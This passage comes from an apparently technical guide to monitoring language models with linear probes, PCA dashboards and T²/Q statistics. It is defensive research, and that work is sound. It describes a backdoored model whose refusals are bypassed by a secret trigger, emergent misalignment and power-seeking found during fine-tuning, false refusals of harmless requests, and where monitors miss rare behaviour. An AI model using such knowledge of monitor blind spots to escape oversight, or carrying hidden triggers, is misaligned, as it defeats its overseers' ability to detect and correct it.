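Logistic regression has no such formula. With labels yᵢ of 1 or 0 and pᵢ for the sigmoid of the score w·hᵢ + b, software searches for the w and b that minimise the average of

−[yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

usually with the penalty on large weights added.

If both classes have the same spread, and that spread is equal in every direction, S⁻¹ only rescales the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the first two methods then give the same direction. If the classes are also normally distributed, the log-odds of the positive class are exactly a linear function of the coordinates, with weights S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), so logistic regression with enough data and no penalty gives that direction too.

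Real activations don't spread evenly, and two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose the property raises the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so that μ₊ − μ₋ = (1, 0). Both coordinates have variance 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both rise with the formality of the text. Then

S = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and S⁻¹(1, 0) is proportional to (1, −0.9)

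The whitened probe puts a large negative weight on the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the property. This subtracts an estimate of the shared noise from the first coordinate. The probe's direction is 42° from the mean difference. With normal distributions, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.76 and detects 9% of positives at 1% FPR, while the whitened probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and detects 49%.

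The correction relies on the two coordinates staying correlated. If new users write texts in which they are uncorrelated, the whitened probe's AUROC drops to 0.70, below the mean difference's unchanged 0.76. Its scores also spread three times as widely, so the old threshold flags 23% of harmless texts instead of 1%. An engineer who expects the traffic to change may reasonably prefer the mean difference, even if it performs slightly worse in testing.

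*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses "filter" for the direction from which a concept is easiest to read and "pattern" for the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In the example, (1, −0.9) is the filter and (1, 0) is the pattern. On Waterbirds, an image dataset with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern. However, the direction was used there to specify a concept, which is not quite the same as raising accurate alarms.

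Whitening also needs far more data. For d = 8,192, S has about 34 million distinct entries, which 200 examples can't determine. The usual remedy is to blend S with a multiple of the identity matrix. Giving the identity more weight brings the result closer to the plain mean difference.

In real models, the three methods can produce almost unrelated directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares them using activations from models given conflicting instructions. Each method separated the classes cleanly, but the average absolute cosine was 0.022 between the mean difference and its whitened version, 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the whitened version and logistic regression. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, have an average absolute cosine of 0.012.

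The mean-difference direction is usually easier to reproduce than the logistic one. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted each method separately on two halves of the data. For English text and last-token activations in the model E2B, the cosine between the two halves' directions was 0.86 for the mean difference and 0.52 for the logistic method. For Yoruba, both figures were near zero, so neither method found a stable direction with that data.

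Llorente-Saguer's best method optimises the ranking of examples directly. For every pair of a harmful activation x and a harmless activation z, it computes the sigmoid of w·(x − z), which is close to 1 when the harmful one scores much higher. It then adjusts the direction w, keeping its length at 1, to raise the average over all 10,000 training pairs. Across the 12 models, this gave an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.975 for the plain mean difference. The gap was larger for detection at 1% FPR, which rose from 71% to 80%. The two directions were only 9° apart on average, partly because the optimisation starts from the mean difference. The mean difference stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, while the optimised direction was still improving at 100.

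These detection rates are uncertain because a 1% rate on 750 harmless test prompts corresponds to only seven or eight prompts. For the base Qwen2.5 model, the mean-difference probe's detection rate had a 95% interval of 50% to 76%.

The signal is still very clear compared with chance. One random direction per model, with its sign chosen afterwards to favour it, gave AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74, and PC1 of the harmless prompts averaged 0.665. Both detected less than 15% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR in every model. Editing out refusals changed the optimised probe's AUROC by at most 0.007, so these probes do not depend on the model's tendency to refuse. Some dedicated text classifiers did better. On the same prompts at 1% FPR, WildGuard (7 billion parameters) detected 99.6%, while ShieldGemma (9 billion) detected only 30%. The probe added about 4 milliseconds per prompt to a running model, compared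 with 50 to 90 for the text classifiers.

### Different directions for the same property

In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one harm direction on the last token of the templated prompt and another on the maximum of each activation coordinate over the prompt's content tokens. At the same layer, the two directions were 73° apart on average. Each had a mean AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of activation it was fitted on, and they still reached 0.94 and 0.98 on the other kind.

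The two directions overlap, since an angle of 73° has a cosine of 0.29, well above chance in about 1,000 dimensions. But removing one direction leaves most of the other intact. When Llorente-Saguer projected the last-token direction out of the max-pooled activations and fitted a new probe, AUROC changed by at most 0.02 in any of the four models.

Projecting out a protocol's own direction had a much larger effect. Removing the mean difference and refitting lowered the average AUROC to 0.598 for max-pooled raw prompts and to 0.780 for the last token of templated prompts. A second table appears to report the same last-token test but gives lower values for two of the models, which would make the average 0.713. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each extraction protocol concentrates the harm signal along one direction.

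However, much of this drop is a mathematical consequence of projecting out the mean difference. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including logistic loss. Projecting out the mean difference makes the two averages equal on the training data. A refitted probe can then use only differences in the shape of the two distributions, or averages that still differ in the test data. The AUROC would therefore be low even if the signal were spread over hundreds of coordinates.

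This also explains why other refitting experiments seem to give the opposite result. Jiang removed the direction of a logistic probe in small sequence models, and a new probe recovered the original accuracy (in one case, 0.987 before and 0.988 after). Jiang illustrates this with an activation that contains the same label twice, h = (y, y), and a probe that uses only the first coordinate. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads the label perfectly. But the mean difference is (1, 1), and projecting that out leaves (0, 0). The same data can therefore make a property look either duplicated or concentrated in one direction, depending on which direction the experimenter removes. Showing whether the model uses the removed direction takes a separate test.

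A probe direction is therefore a weighted sum that separates a particular set of examples at a particular layer, with a particular template and pooling rule. It is not the one place where the model stores the concept. The extraction settings and model version have to be saved with the probe's weights and matched exactly when the monitor runs. In the Gemma-3 family, the base model's harm direction was about 73° from the chat model's. When used on the chat model, the base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected only 18% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR, compared with 75% for the chat model's own direction.

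### Properties that occupy several directions

"Harmful" covers racial hatred, weapons and employment scams, and one direction need not represent them all. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 separate probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each type of harm, in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They used 10 prompts per type, with 10 Alpaca prompts as the harmless class. They trained the probes on the output of the attention step, which worked slightly better than the residual stream.

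To see how many directions the 55 weight vectors really span, Shah and colleagues put them in a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The effective rank is the smallest K for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

With τ = 0.95, it was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors had equal lengths and spread evenly around a common direction, two typical probes would be only about 18° apart, so the 55 probes are nearly the same. The design may partly explain this, because all 55 had to separate their harmful prompts from the same kind of harmless text, and anything distinctive about Alpaca's style would appear in every probe.

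One shared direction still doesn't contain all the information a linear probe can use to detect the property. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction, trained new probes and again found high accuracy. The new directions were also nearly the same as one another, though less so than the original ones, and their effective rank was 1 at every layer only when τ was 0.84 or lower. These accuracies are rough because there were so few prompts per probe, and the original probes averaged only 65% accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets.

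Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found directions without fitting a probe. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests more often, fitted a linear map from its activations before training to those afterwards, and ranked directions by how much training had changed the activations along them. In later layers, the top-ranked direction predicted refusal well. Lower-ranked directions corresponded to features of a request's phrasing. One at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and was associated with less refusal. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, and was associated with more refusal.

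These directions describe what the extra training changed, so they leave out anything the model represented before it. Pan and colleagues compared a standard refusal probe with the top 100 of these directions at each layer. The probe had a cosine near zero with all of them, yet the best single direction predicted refusal about as accurately as the probe did. Pan and colleagues infer that the probe is a sum of several safety directions. This is plausible, since the sum of 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of only 0.1 with each, but the probe could also lie mostly outside those 100 directions.

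Such a sum can make a monitor less reliable when the mix of requests changes. If many harmful training examples use fictional framing, the probe may give weight to fiction itself and score a novelist's harmless request higher. Separate probes for each type of harm make an alarm easier to interpret, but their false alarms can add up. If 55 probes each flagged 1% of harmless conversations independently, together they would flag 42%. Nearly parallel probes would flag mostly the same conversations, which would lower the total but also leave less reason to use so many probes.

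### What a linear probe cannot read

Some properties depend on a combination of facts. Suppose a user supplies a document and asks a yes-or-no question about it. Coordinate 1 is 1 if the document's answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and coordinate 2 records the model's reply in the same way. The monitor should catch replies that contradict the document:

| Activation | Contradiction? | Linear score |
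|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | b |
| (1, 1) | no | w₁ + w₂ + b |
| (1, 0) | yes | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | yes | w₂ + b |

This is the exclusive-or problem. The scores of the two contradictory cases add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two consistent cases, so no choice of weights can score both contradictory cases above both consistent ones. If all four cases are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Both classes also have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so the mean difference is zero.

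The information is still present, because (h₁ − h₂)² is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. A linear probe also fails if a property depends on distance, for example if the property is present when a coordinate is near 0 and absent when the coordinate is near 2 or −2. So a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a layer lacks the information. The model may compute the combination and write the result along a single direction in a later layer, so it makes sense to test several layers before trying more complicated probes.

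### What more flexible probes add and cost

A quadratic probe adds products of coordinates to the weighted sum. With d = 8,192, a full table of products needs 67 million weights. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, reduced this by using powers of a few learned projections:

s = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to the highest order, and r runs over 64 directions for each order. In the contradiction example, a single squared term with u = (1, −1) is enough. At d = 8,192, each extra order adds about 524,000 weights, while the linear probe has 8,193 in total.

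Oldfield and colleagues trained the probes on WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives their F1 scores on the test set, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of harmful prompts caught. The last column is a small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP):

| Model | Linear | Fifth-order polynomial | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
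| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 85.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 87.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 83.77 |

The polynomial gained between 0.04 and 1.35 points. All the linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, so better training data would probably help more than a more complicated formula. The training set had about 69,000 examples, and Oldfield and colleagues expect that small datasets may need stronger regularisation. To limit the extra computation, the monitor can evaluate the linear part first and add higher orders only when the linear part gives a probability close to 0.5. With suitable cutoffs, this often performed as well as the full polynomial while using little more computation on average than the linear probe.

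Attention probes replace the fixed pooling rule with a learned one. One set of weights q determines how much each token counts, and another set v determines its score:

s = Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

This doubles the number of weights and lets the probe concentrate on the few tokens that matter. A probe can also have several such pairs, called heads. In EleutherAI's comparison, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling, while those with one head had mixed results. Attention probes were not clearly better where the last token worked best. Suitable position weights would reproduce the last-token probe exactly, so training evidently does not always find the best weights.

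Reading several layers gives a probe more information, but also more ways to overfit. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), linear probes on the activations of all layers together performed about as well as those on a single layer 80% of the way through the model. Small neural networks did worse with all layers than with that one. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes several alternatives that read six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The simplest averages the outputs of separate linear probes and leaves out layers where the probe barely learned anything. The most flexible is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers. For a model with d = 8,192, the six-layer designs collect 49,152 numbers for every token they read, six times as many as a single-layer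 probe.

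## Building and reading a PCA dashboard

A PCA dashboard needs no labels, so it appeals to operators worried about problems that nobody has labelled yet. But PCA ranks directions by variance alone, and a rare kind of conversation adds very little variance. PCA has mostly worked where researchers chose the comparison themselves, for example by averaging a model's activations over many responses in each of several hundred roles. Both the mathematics and the available tests suggest that a PCA dashboard will miss a few bad conversations mixed into ordinary traffic.

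### Constructing the display

1. Choose reference data. A few thousand ordinary conversations will do, provided they pass through the same software as live traffic. Take one activation per conversation, always at the same layer and token position, since mixing positions lets massive activations take over PC1.
2. Subtract the reference mean μ, and decide whether to scale the activations.
3. Compute the principal components and keep the first k. Save μ, any scaling, the k directions and their eigenvalues.
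4. Plot each new activation h at its coordinates tⱼ = uⱼ·(h − μ), where uⱼ is the j-th saved direction.

Step 4 should use the saved values. If software refits the components every night, the axes rotate a little each time, and yesterday's points can't be compared with today's. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, because the data varies as much along −u as along u, so a refit may flip the whole cloud of points to the other side of the screen even though the traffic hasn't changed.

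Engineers often choose k, the number of components to keep, to reach a target share of the variance, such as 95%. Reaching that target doesn't guarantee that the components retain information about rare cases. In *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, Tembine (2026) constructs an example where the kept components hold over 99.9999% of the variance but no information about a rare class, so even the best possible classifier on those components gives every case the same answer.

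Another way to choose k is to keep only the components whose eigenvalues exceed the largest eigenvalue from PCA on shuffled data. Shuffling each coordinate separately across the reference activations preserves its variance but removes its correlations with the others. This test filters out directions that arose by chance, but it can't identify the ones relevant to safety.

The reference data also determine what the axes can represent. If all the reference conversations are harmless, the components describe how harmless conversations differ. Harm then shows up on the plot only if it happens to move activations along one of those directions. For PCA to find a direction specific to harm, the reference data must include a surprisingly large number of harmful conversations.

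### How rare a group PCA can find

Suppose a share p of the activations is shifted by a vector δ and the rest are unaffected. The overall mean then moves by pδ. The shifted activations lie (1 − p)δ from the new mean, and the others lie −pδ from it. The shift therefore adds this much variance along δ:

p(1 − p)²‖δ‖² + (1 − p)p²‖δ‖² = p(1 − p)‖δ‖²

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. The same formula explained why rare massive activations dominate PC1, but a shift caused by the meaning of a conversation is much shorter.

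If activations have d = 4,096 coordinates and random variation of variance 1 in every direction, and the shift δ has length 4, then a probe that points exactly along δ produces scores that form two bell curves four standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

PCA has to find δ first, and chance gets in the way. With n = 10,000 activations and no shift at all, some direction in the sample will appear to have a variance of about (1 + √(d/n))² = 2.69, although the true variance is 1 everywhere. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché established in 2005 how large a real effect must be to stand out from this. The added variance has to exceed

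√(d/n) = √(4,096/10,000) = 0.64

With ‖δ‖ = 4, this requires p to be above about 4.2%. Below the threshold, PC1 is essentially a random direction. Above it, later extensions of the result give the angle between PC1 and δ. Writing θ for the added variance and γ for d/n,

cos² = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ)

The table compares PC1 with a mean-difference probe fitted on the same 10,000 activations with correct labels. Both columns give the expected AUROC on new data, according to these formulas:

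| Share shifted | Added variance | PC1, no labels | Mean-difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 4% | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Labels are most useful when the shifted group makes up about 1% of activations, where PCA doesn't detect it but a probe works fairly well. At 0.1%, the sample contains only ten shifted activations, so the probe does poorly too. More data lowers PCA's detection threshold, but slowly. PCA would need about 16 million activations, including 16,000 from the group, to detect a group that makes up 0.1% of traffic.

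The threshold assumes that the activations are independent of one another, that their random variation is equal in all directions, and that only a few directions carry shifts. The formula is exact only in the limit where d and n grow together, so in a finite sample the change is more gradual than the table shows. The original proof covered complex-valued normal data, and later work extended it to real-valued data.

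Language model activations break the first two assumptions. Tokens from the same conversation are not independent, so using the token count as n overestimates what PCA can find. Uneven variance can help if it lowers the effective dimension of the activations, but it usually also means that topic, language and format occupy the leading components. In the example, the shift adds a variance of at most ‖δ‖²/4 = 4, when half the activations are shifted. If topic has a variance of 50 along some direction, harm can't become PC1 whatever share of the activations is harmful, even with unlimited data. It might be the thirtieth component, which few people will plot.

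### A missed harm direction and a missed trigger

Llorente-Saguer tested PC1 of harmless prompts as a harm detector and found a mean AUROC of only 0.665. Choosing the sign of PC1 from the test results slightly inflated this figure. At a 1% false-positive rate, PC1 detected under 5% of harmful prompts in every model.

The angle between PC1 and the mean-difference direction for harm explains the failure. It averaged 82°, so only about a seventh of the harm shift lies along PC1, the direction in which harmless prompts already vary the most.

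In the second case, the group was in the data but was too small to stand out in the first two components. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model trained to refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger string appears. For each prompt, they joined the activations from all layers at the start of the reply into one vector. They then ran PCA on 313 harmful prompts, 313 similar harmless ones, and a varying number of harmful prompts with the trigger added. The first two components clearly separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were ten.

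The formula predicts roughly this result. The triggered prompts made up a third of the data in the first run and 1.6% in the second, so p(1 − p) fell from 0.22 to 0.015 and the added variance shrank by a factor of 14. Real traffic would probably contain an even smaller share of triggered prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for concept detection, where PCA's F1 score fell from 0.695 on balanced data to 0.038 when only 1% of examples were positive. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because F1 depends on precision, which falls for any detector when positives become rare. A detector that catches 70% of positives and flags 30% of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and 0.04 at 1% positives. The drop mostly shows that PCA was already a mediocre detector on balanced data. Sparse autoencoders had almost the same score on balanced data, 0.702,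 but fell only to 0.239.

### Why averages and chosen contrasts work

PCA's best-known success with language models is the Assistant Axis, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of that name. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five instructions, for 1,200 responses per character. After a judge model removed responses that didn't fit the character, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the response tokens for each character, keeping full and partial role-play separate. They then ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 averages per model.

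PC1 had a clear meaning, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour lay close to the consultant extreme. The order of roles along PC1 was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were less consistent, and Gemma's third component was almost unrelated to the other two models' third components.

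Averaging activations within groups and weighting the groups equally both help PCA find the shift. Averaging m independent activations divides their random variance by m but doesn't change the shift between groups. Equal weighting raises p(1 − p) towards its maximum of 0.25. In the earlier example, suppose half of the groups carry the shift of length 4 and each group average covers 100 activations. The added variance is 4 and the random variance is 0.01, so their ratio is 400, compared with 0.016 on raw traffic with 0.1% of conversations shifted. With 400 such averages, the ratio only needs to exceed √(4,096/400) = 3.2.

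The same preparation limits how far the result applies to ordinary traffic. In 18,777 normal chat responses that Lu and colleagues measured, all the components of this role space together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance. PCA run directly on those responses might not have produced the Assistant Axis as the first component (PC1). Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis without PCA, as the average assistant activation minus the average role activation, because PC1 may not have the same meaning in every model. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this difference and PC1 was above 0.71 in all three models. Although PCA was useful for discovering the axis, the mean difference is a safer direction to monitor.

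In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing help kept models near the assistant end, while conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature moved them steadily away. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position after each turn, but only 10% of the variation in the change from one turn to the next. A falling line on such a chart may therefore be largely due to the user's messages becoming more emotional.

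Distance from the assistant end is also only a moderate warning sign. It correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Monitoring a model during training

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring training runs instead of conversations. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can also make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues wanted to detect this from activations alone, without testing the model's behaviour every few steps.

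They first computed seven mean-difference directions in the original model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations at the last input token, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. In a PCA of the seven coordinates across 48 training runs, one axis explained 78.6% of the variance. Movement along that axis mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking.

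The 78.6% needs to be compared with random drift, which would also put much of its variance on one axis because the seven directions overlap. The observed share was 24 percentage points above the 95th percentile of simulated random drift, which was therefore about 54%. So the axis is real, but the 78.6% is much less surprising than a reader might assume.

The alarm itself used labels. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a predictor of the rate of misaligned answers and flagged checkpoints with a predicted rate above 6%. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 468 checkpoints from new datasets, of which 217 were dangerous:

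| Input to the predictor | Dangerous missed | Safe flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait coordinates | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Position on the main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| First seven components of raw activation shifts | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the average shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |

The third row is the closest to an ordinary PCA dashboard. Its AUROC was no better than that of measuring how far the average activation had moved, but it missed fewer dangerous checkpoints at the same false-positive rate. The choice of traits made a larger difference. Monitoring seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and monitoring seven random directions missed 43.9%.

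A single axis also misses important differences in behavior. Two Llama runs reached almost the same position on the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. In another test, the researchers trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe advice in response to the same prompts. In Llama, the safe training moved activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did. Yet after safe training, all four models gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time.

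The monitor rarely gave early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the misalignment rate passed 6% in four, at the checkpoint where the rate passed 6% in 16, and later in four. Its accuracy also depended on the type of training. The original predictors were fitted on runs that trained only a small set of added weights, and they missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training could change all the weights. A predictor fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. Refitting it on that model's own data reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

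*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) also suggests that much of what PCA finds in fine-tuning is general drift. It compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained towards a different trait. Their average activation shifts all had positive cosines with one another, even for traits with opposite effects on behaviour. A shared direction made up about half the length of each shift. Only one of six groupings found in the models' behaviour appeared in their activations more strongly than chance. An engineer comparing several trained versions should therefore subtract their average shift before giving PC1 a name such as "honesty".

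### FlowLens and false refusals

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowLens, a method that applies PCA across layers. FlowLens takes the last token's activation at every layer for many prompts, treats each activation as a separate data point, and subtracts the overall mean. It keeps three components because an estimate based on distances between neighbouring points put the data's dimension at 2.98.

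Liu and colleagues used it to study false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request, such as a request for help to "smash" an exam. They trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B with different shares of safety examples and compared each version's third component with the third component of a version trained without any. As the share rose from 0% to 40%, the cosine between the two components fell from 1.0 to 0.85 and the false refusal rate rose from 63% to 84%. Training on safety examples alone gave a cosine of 0.75 and a false refusal rate of 97%. A dashboard could use this cosine to warn that training has changed the model's internal geometry in a way that often accompanies over-caution.

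The cause of the link is less clear. The paper attributes it to variance concentrating in a few components, and proposes an extra training penalty to reduce that concentration. But the penalty's formula is minus the share of variance in the top components, so minimising it makes the variance more concentrated. Models trained this way refused harmless requests far less often, by about 35 percentage points on one test. This result is useful, but it contradicts the explanation that concentration causes false refusals. The paper also acknowledges that looking only at the leading components may miss structure in directions with little variance.

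### Probes that use only a few components

Some researchers run PCA first and then train a probe on the leading components. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used 16 components of Qwen3-1.7B's activations to predict whether the model would refuse a question it couldn't answer or give a confident wrong answer. The AUROC was 0.944 at the best layer. Using 4 to 64 components led to similar conclusions. With only two components, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 73.2% for always predicting that the model would answer wrongly.

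*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) kept 64 components of the activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Trained probes distinguished rhetorical from genuine questions with AUROCs of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. The main patterns for mean-difference probes were similar with the full activations.

Dropping components can help when examples are scarce. Kazei had only 549 examples, counting both refusals and wrong answers, for 2,048 coordinates, so an unrestricted probe could easily have fitted noise. But the classes in both studies were common. In Kazei's study, 19% of all the questions led to refusals, and in the other, rhetorical questions made up about half of the larger dataset. PCA has a good chance of keeping the relevant direction when a class is that common. If a team compresses activations with PCA fitted on ordinary traffic and later trains a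 probe for something that occurs once in a thousand conversations, PCA may already have discarded the direction the probe needs.

The refusal result also shows that good separation on a plot can have a simple explanation. Every refusal was to a question about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year, so part of the separation may come from dates in the text.

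### Measuring what the plot leaves out

Chemical plants have a similar monitoring problem, with many sensors and faults that nobody has seen before. Engineers there have used PCA since at least the 1990s, and *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a simulated plant for testing AI agents, also relies on it for monitoring. The usual practice is to track two numbers for each new measurement. With k saved components and eigenvalues λⱼ, they are:

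T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

Q = ‖h − μ‖² − (t₁² + t₂² + … + tₖ²)

T² measures unusual movement within the kept components. Dividing by λⱼ gives movement more weight in directions where the reference data vary little. Q is the squared distance from the activation to the space that the kept components span.

In the toy example from the first section, the reference data had variances of 100, 1 and 0 along three axes, and the plot showed the first two. The activation (30, 0, 0) looks extreme on the plot but has a T² of only 9, while (0, 5, 0) looks close to the centre but has a T² of 25. The activation (0, 0, 30) appears exactly at the centre and has a T² of 0, but its Q is 900, while every reference activation has a Q of 0. A plot of leading components doesn't show Q, so it misses the departures that are least like the reference data.

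Q has its own weakness, which is that it sums noise from thousands of directions and so nearly hides small shifts. In the example with d = 4,096, unit variance and ten kept components, Q averages 4,086 with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of length 4 outside those components adds only 16 to that average. The AUROC of Q is then 0.55, whereas a probe along the shift would reach 0.998. A shift of length 20 adds 400, which is more than four standard deviations, so Q can reveal a large shift even in a direction nobody anticipated.

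Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, measured how well such distances work on real models. They tested methods that detect unsafe text after learning only from safe text. One baseline, the Mahalanobis distance, is the square root of T² when all components are kept, and its AUROC ranged from 0.756 to 0.914 across six models. One of the new methods resembles Q because it approximates each activation using features common in similar safe text and measures the error. It scored between 0.794 and 0.919. Linear probes trained with unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993.

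Distances from normal data thus contain information about safety, but when labels exist, a probe trained on them does much better. The gap might be smaller for a kind of harm missing from the probe's training data.

Limits for T² and Q should come from reference conversations that weren't used to fit the components, since PCA also fits chance patterns in its data. A simpler rule is to flag any activation whose projection onto a saved direction falls outside the range of earlier values. Zhong and Raghunathan show that with t directions and n earlier examples, the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n, or 0.2% for ten directions and 10,000 examples. This bound holds only while harmless traffic stays the same, and it doesn't guarantee that harmful cases will fall outside the range.

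### Smooth curves over time

An operator who also wants to know whether activations are changing from week to week might average each day's activations, run PCA on the daily averages and plot the result. The plot may well show a smooth, striking curve even if the averages have wandered at random.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, where each position equals the last one plus a random step. When there are many more dimensions than steps, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

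6/(π²k²)

where π is the usual 3.14. PC1 therefore holds 61%, PC2 15% and PC3 7%. After step t of n, the position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). PC1 moves smoothly from one extreme to the other, and PC2 goes out and comes back. Plotted against each other, they form a neat parabola. A walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

Ninety daily averages with 4,096 coordinates each easily meet the condition. Someone who sees 61% of the variance on PC1 and a clean arc could readily conclude that the model, or its users, had moved steadily in one direction and then turned.

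Slow changes in the daily averages can produce this pattern, but fluctuations around a fixed value don't, because each day's fluctuation is independent of the last. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks that are pulled back towards a centre. These behave like free random walks until they are far enough out for the pull to balance the random steps. A dashboard that covers only a few weeks may show just this first phase.

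A random walk can also produce a high PC1 share, so a high share alone isn't proof of a steady trend. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026), PC1 accounts for 78% to 81% of the squared movement of a transformer's weights during training. The analysis measures movement from the starting point without subtracting the average position, and under that convention a pure random walk has an expected PC1 share of 8/π², or about 81%.

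Depth can produce the same effect as time, because each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so activations across layers are also running sums. If every prompt receives roughly the same update at each layer, PCA will draw a smooth shared curve even when successive updates point in unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues interpret the smooth, layer-ordered curves in FlowLens plots as a coherent path through the model, but this accumulation could also produce them. Activations also grow about a hundredfold in length between the first and last layers of Llama-3.2-1B, which by itself spreads the points out by depth.

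Fitting the direction in advance avoids much of this problem. Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis from role-play data before measuring conversations along it, so the axis did not depend on how those conversations happened to vary.

### Checks with planted shifts, time order and refits

The most useful check is to plant a shift of known size. The team can add the same vector to a small, random share of real harmless activations. The mean difference for a property the team already has labels for, at its measured length, is a good choice of vector. The team then raises the share from 0.1% to 10% and records when the plot, T² or Q visibly changes. The test should cover both the saved components and a refit that includes the planted cases. If planting the shift in 2% of activations produces no visible change, an unchanged dashboard is not evidence that the real share is below 2%.

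For patterns over time, simply shuffling the days achieves little. PCA ignores the order of its data, so the components and their variance shares stay exactly the same. Three other comparisons answer different questions:

- Shuffle individual conversations between days, recompute the daily averages and refit. If the result looks like the original, the apparent change may be sampling noise.
- Compute the change from each day to the next, flip the sign of each change at random, add them up again and refit. This produces random walks with realistic step sizes. A real trend should give PC1 a larger share than nearly all of them.
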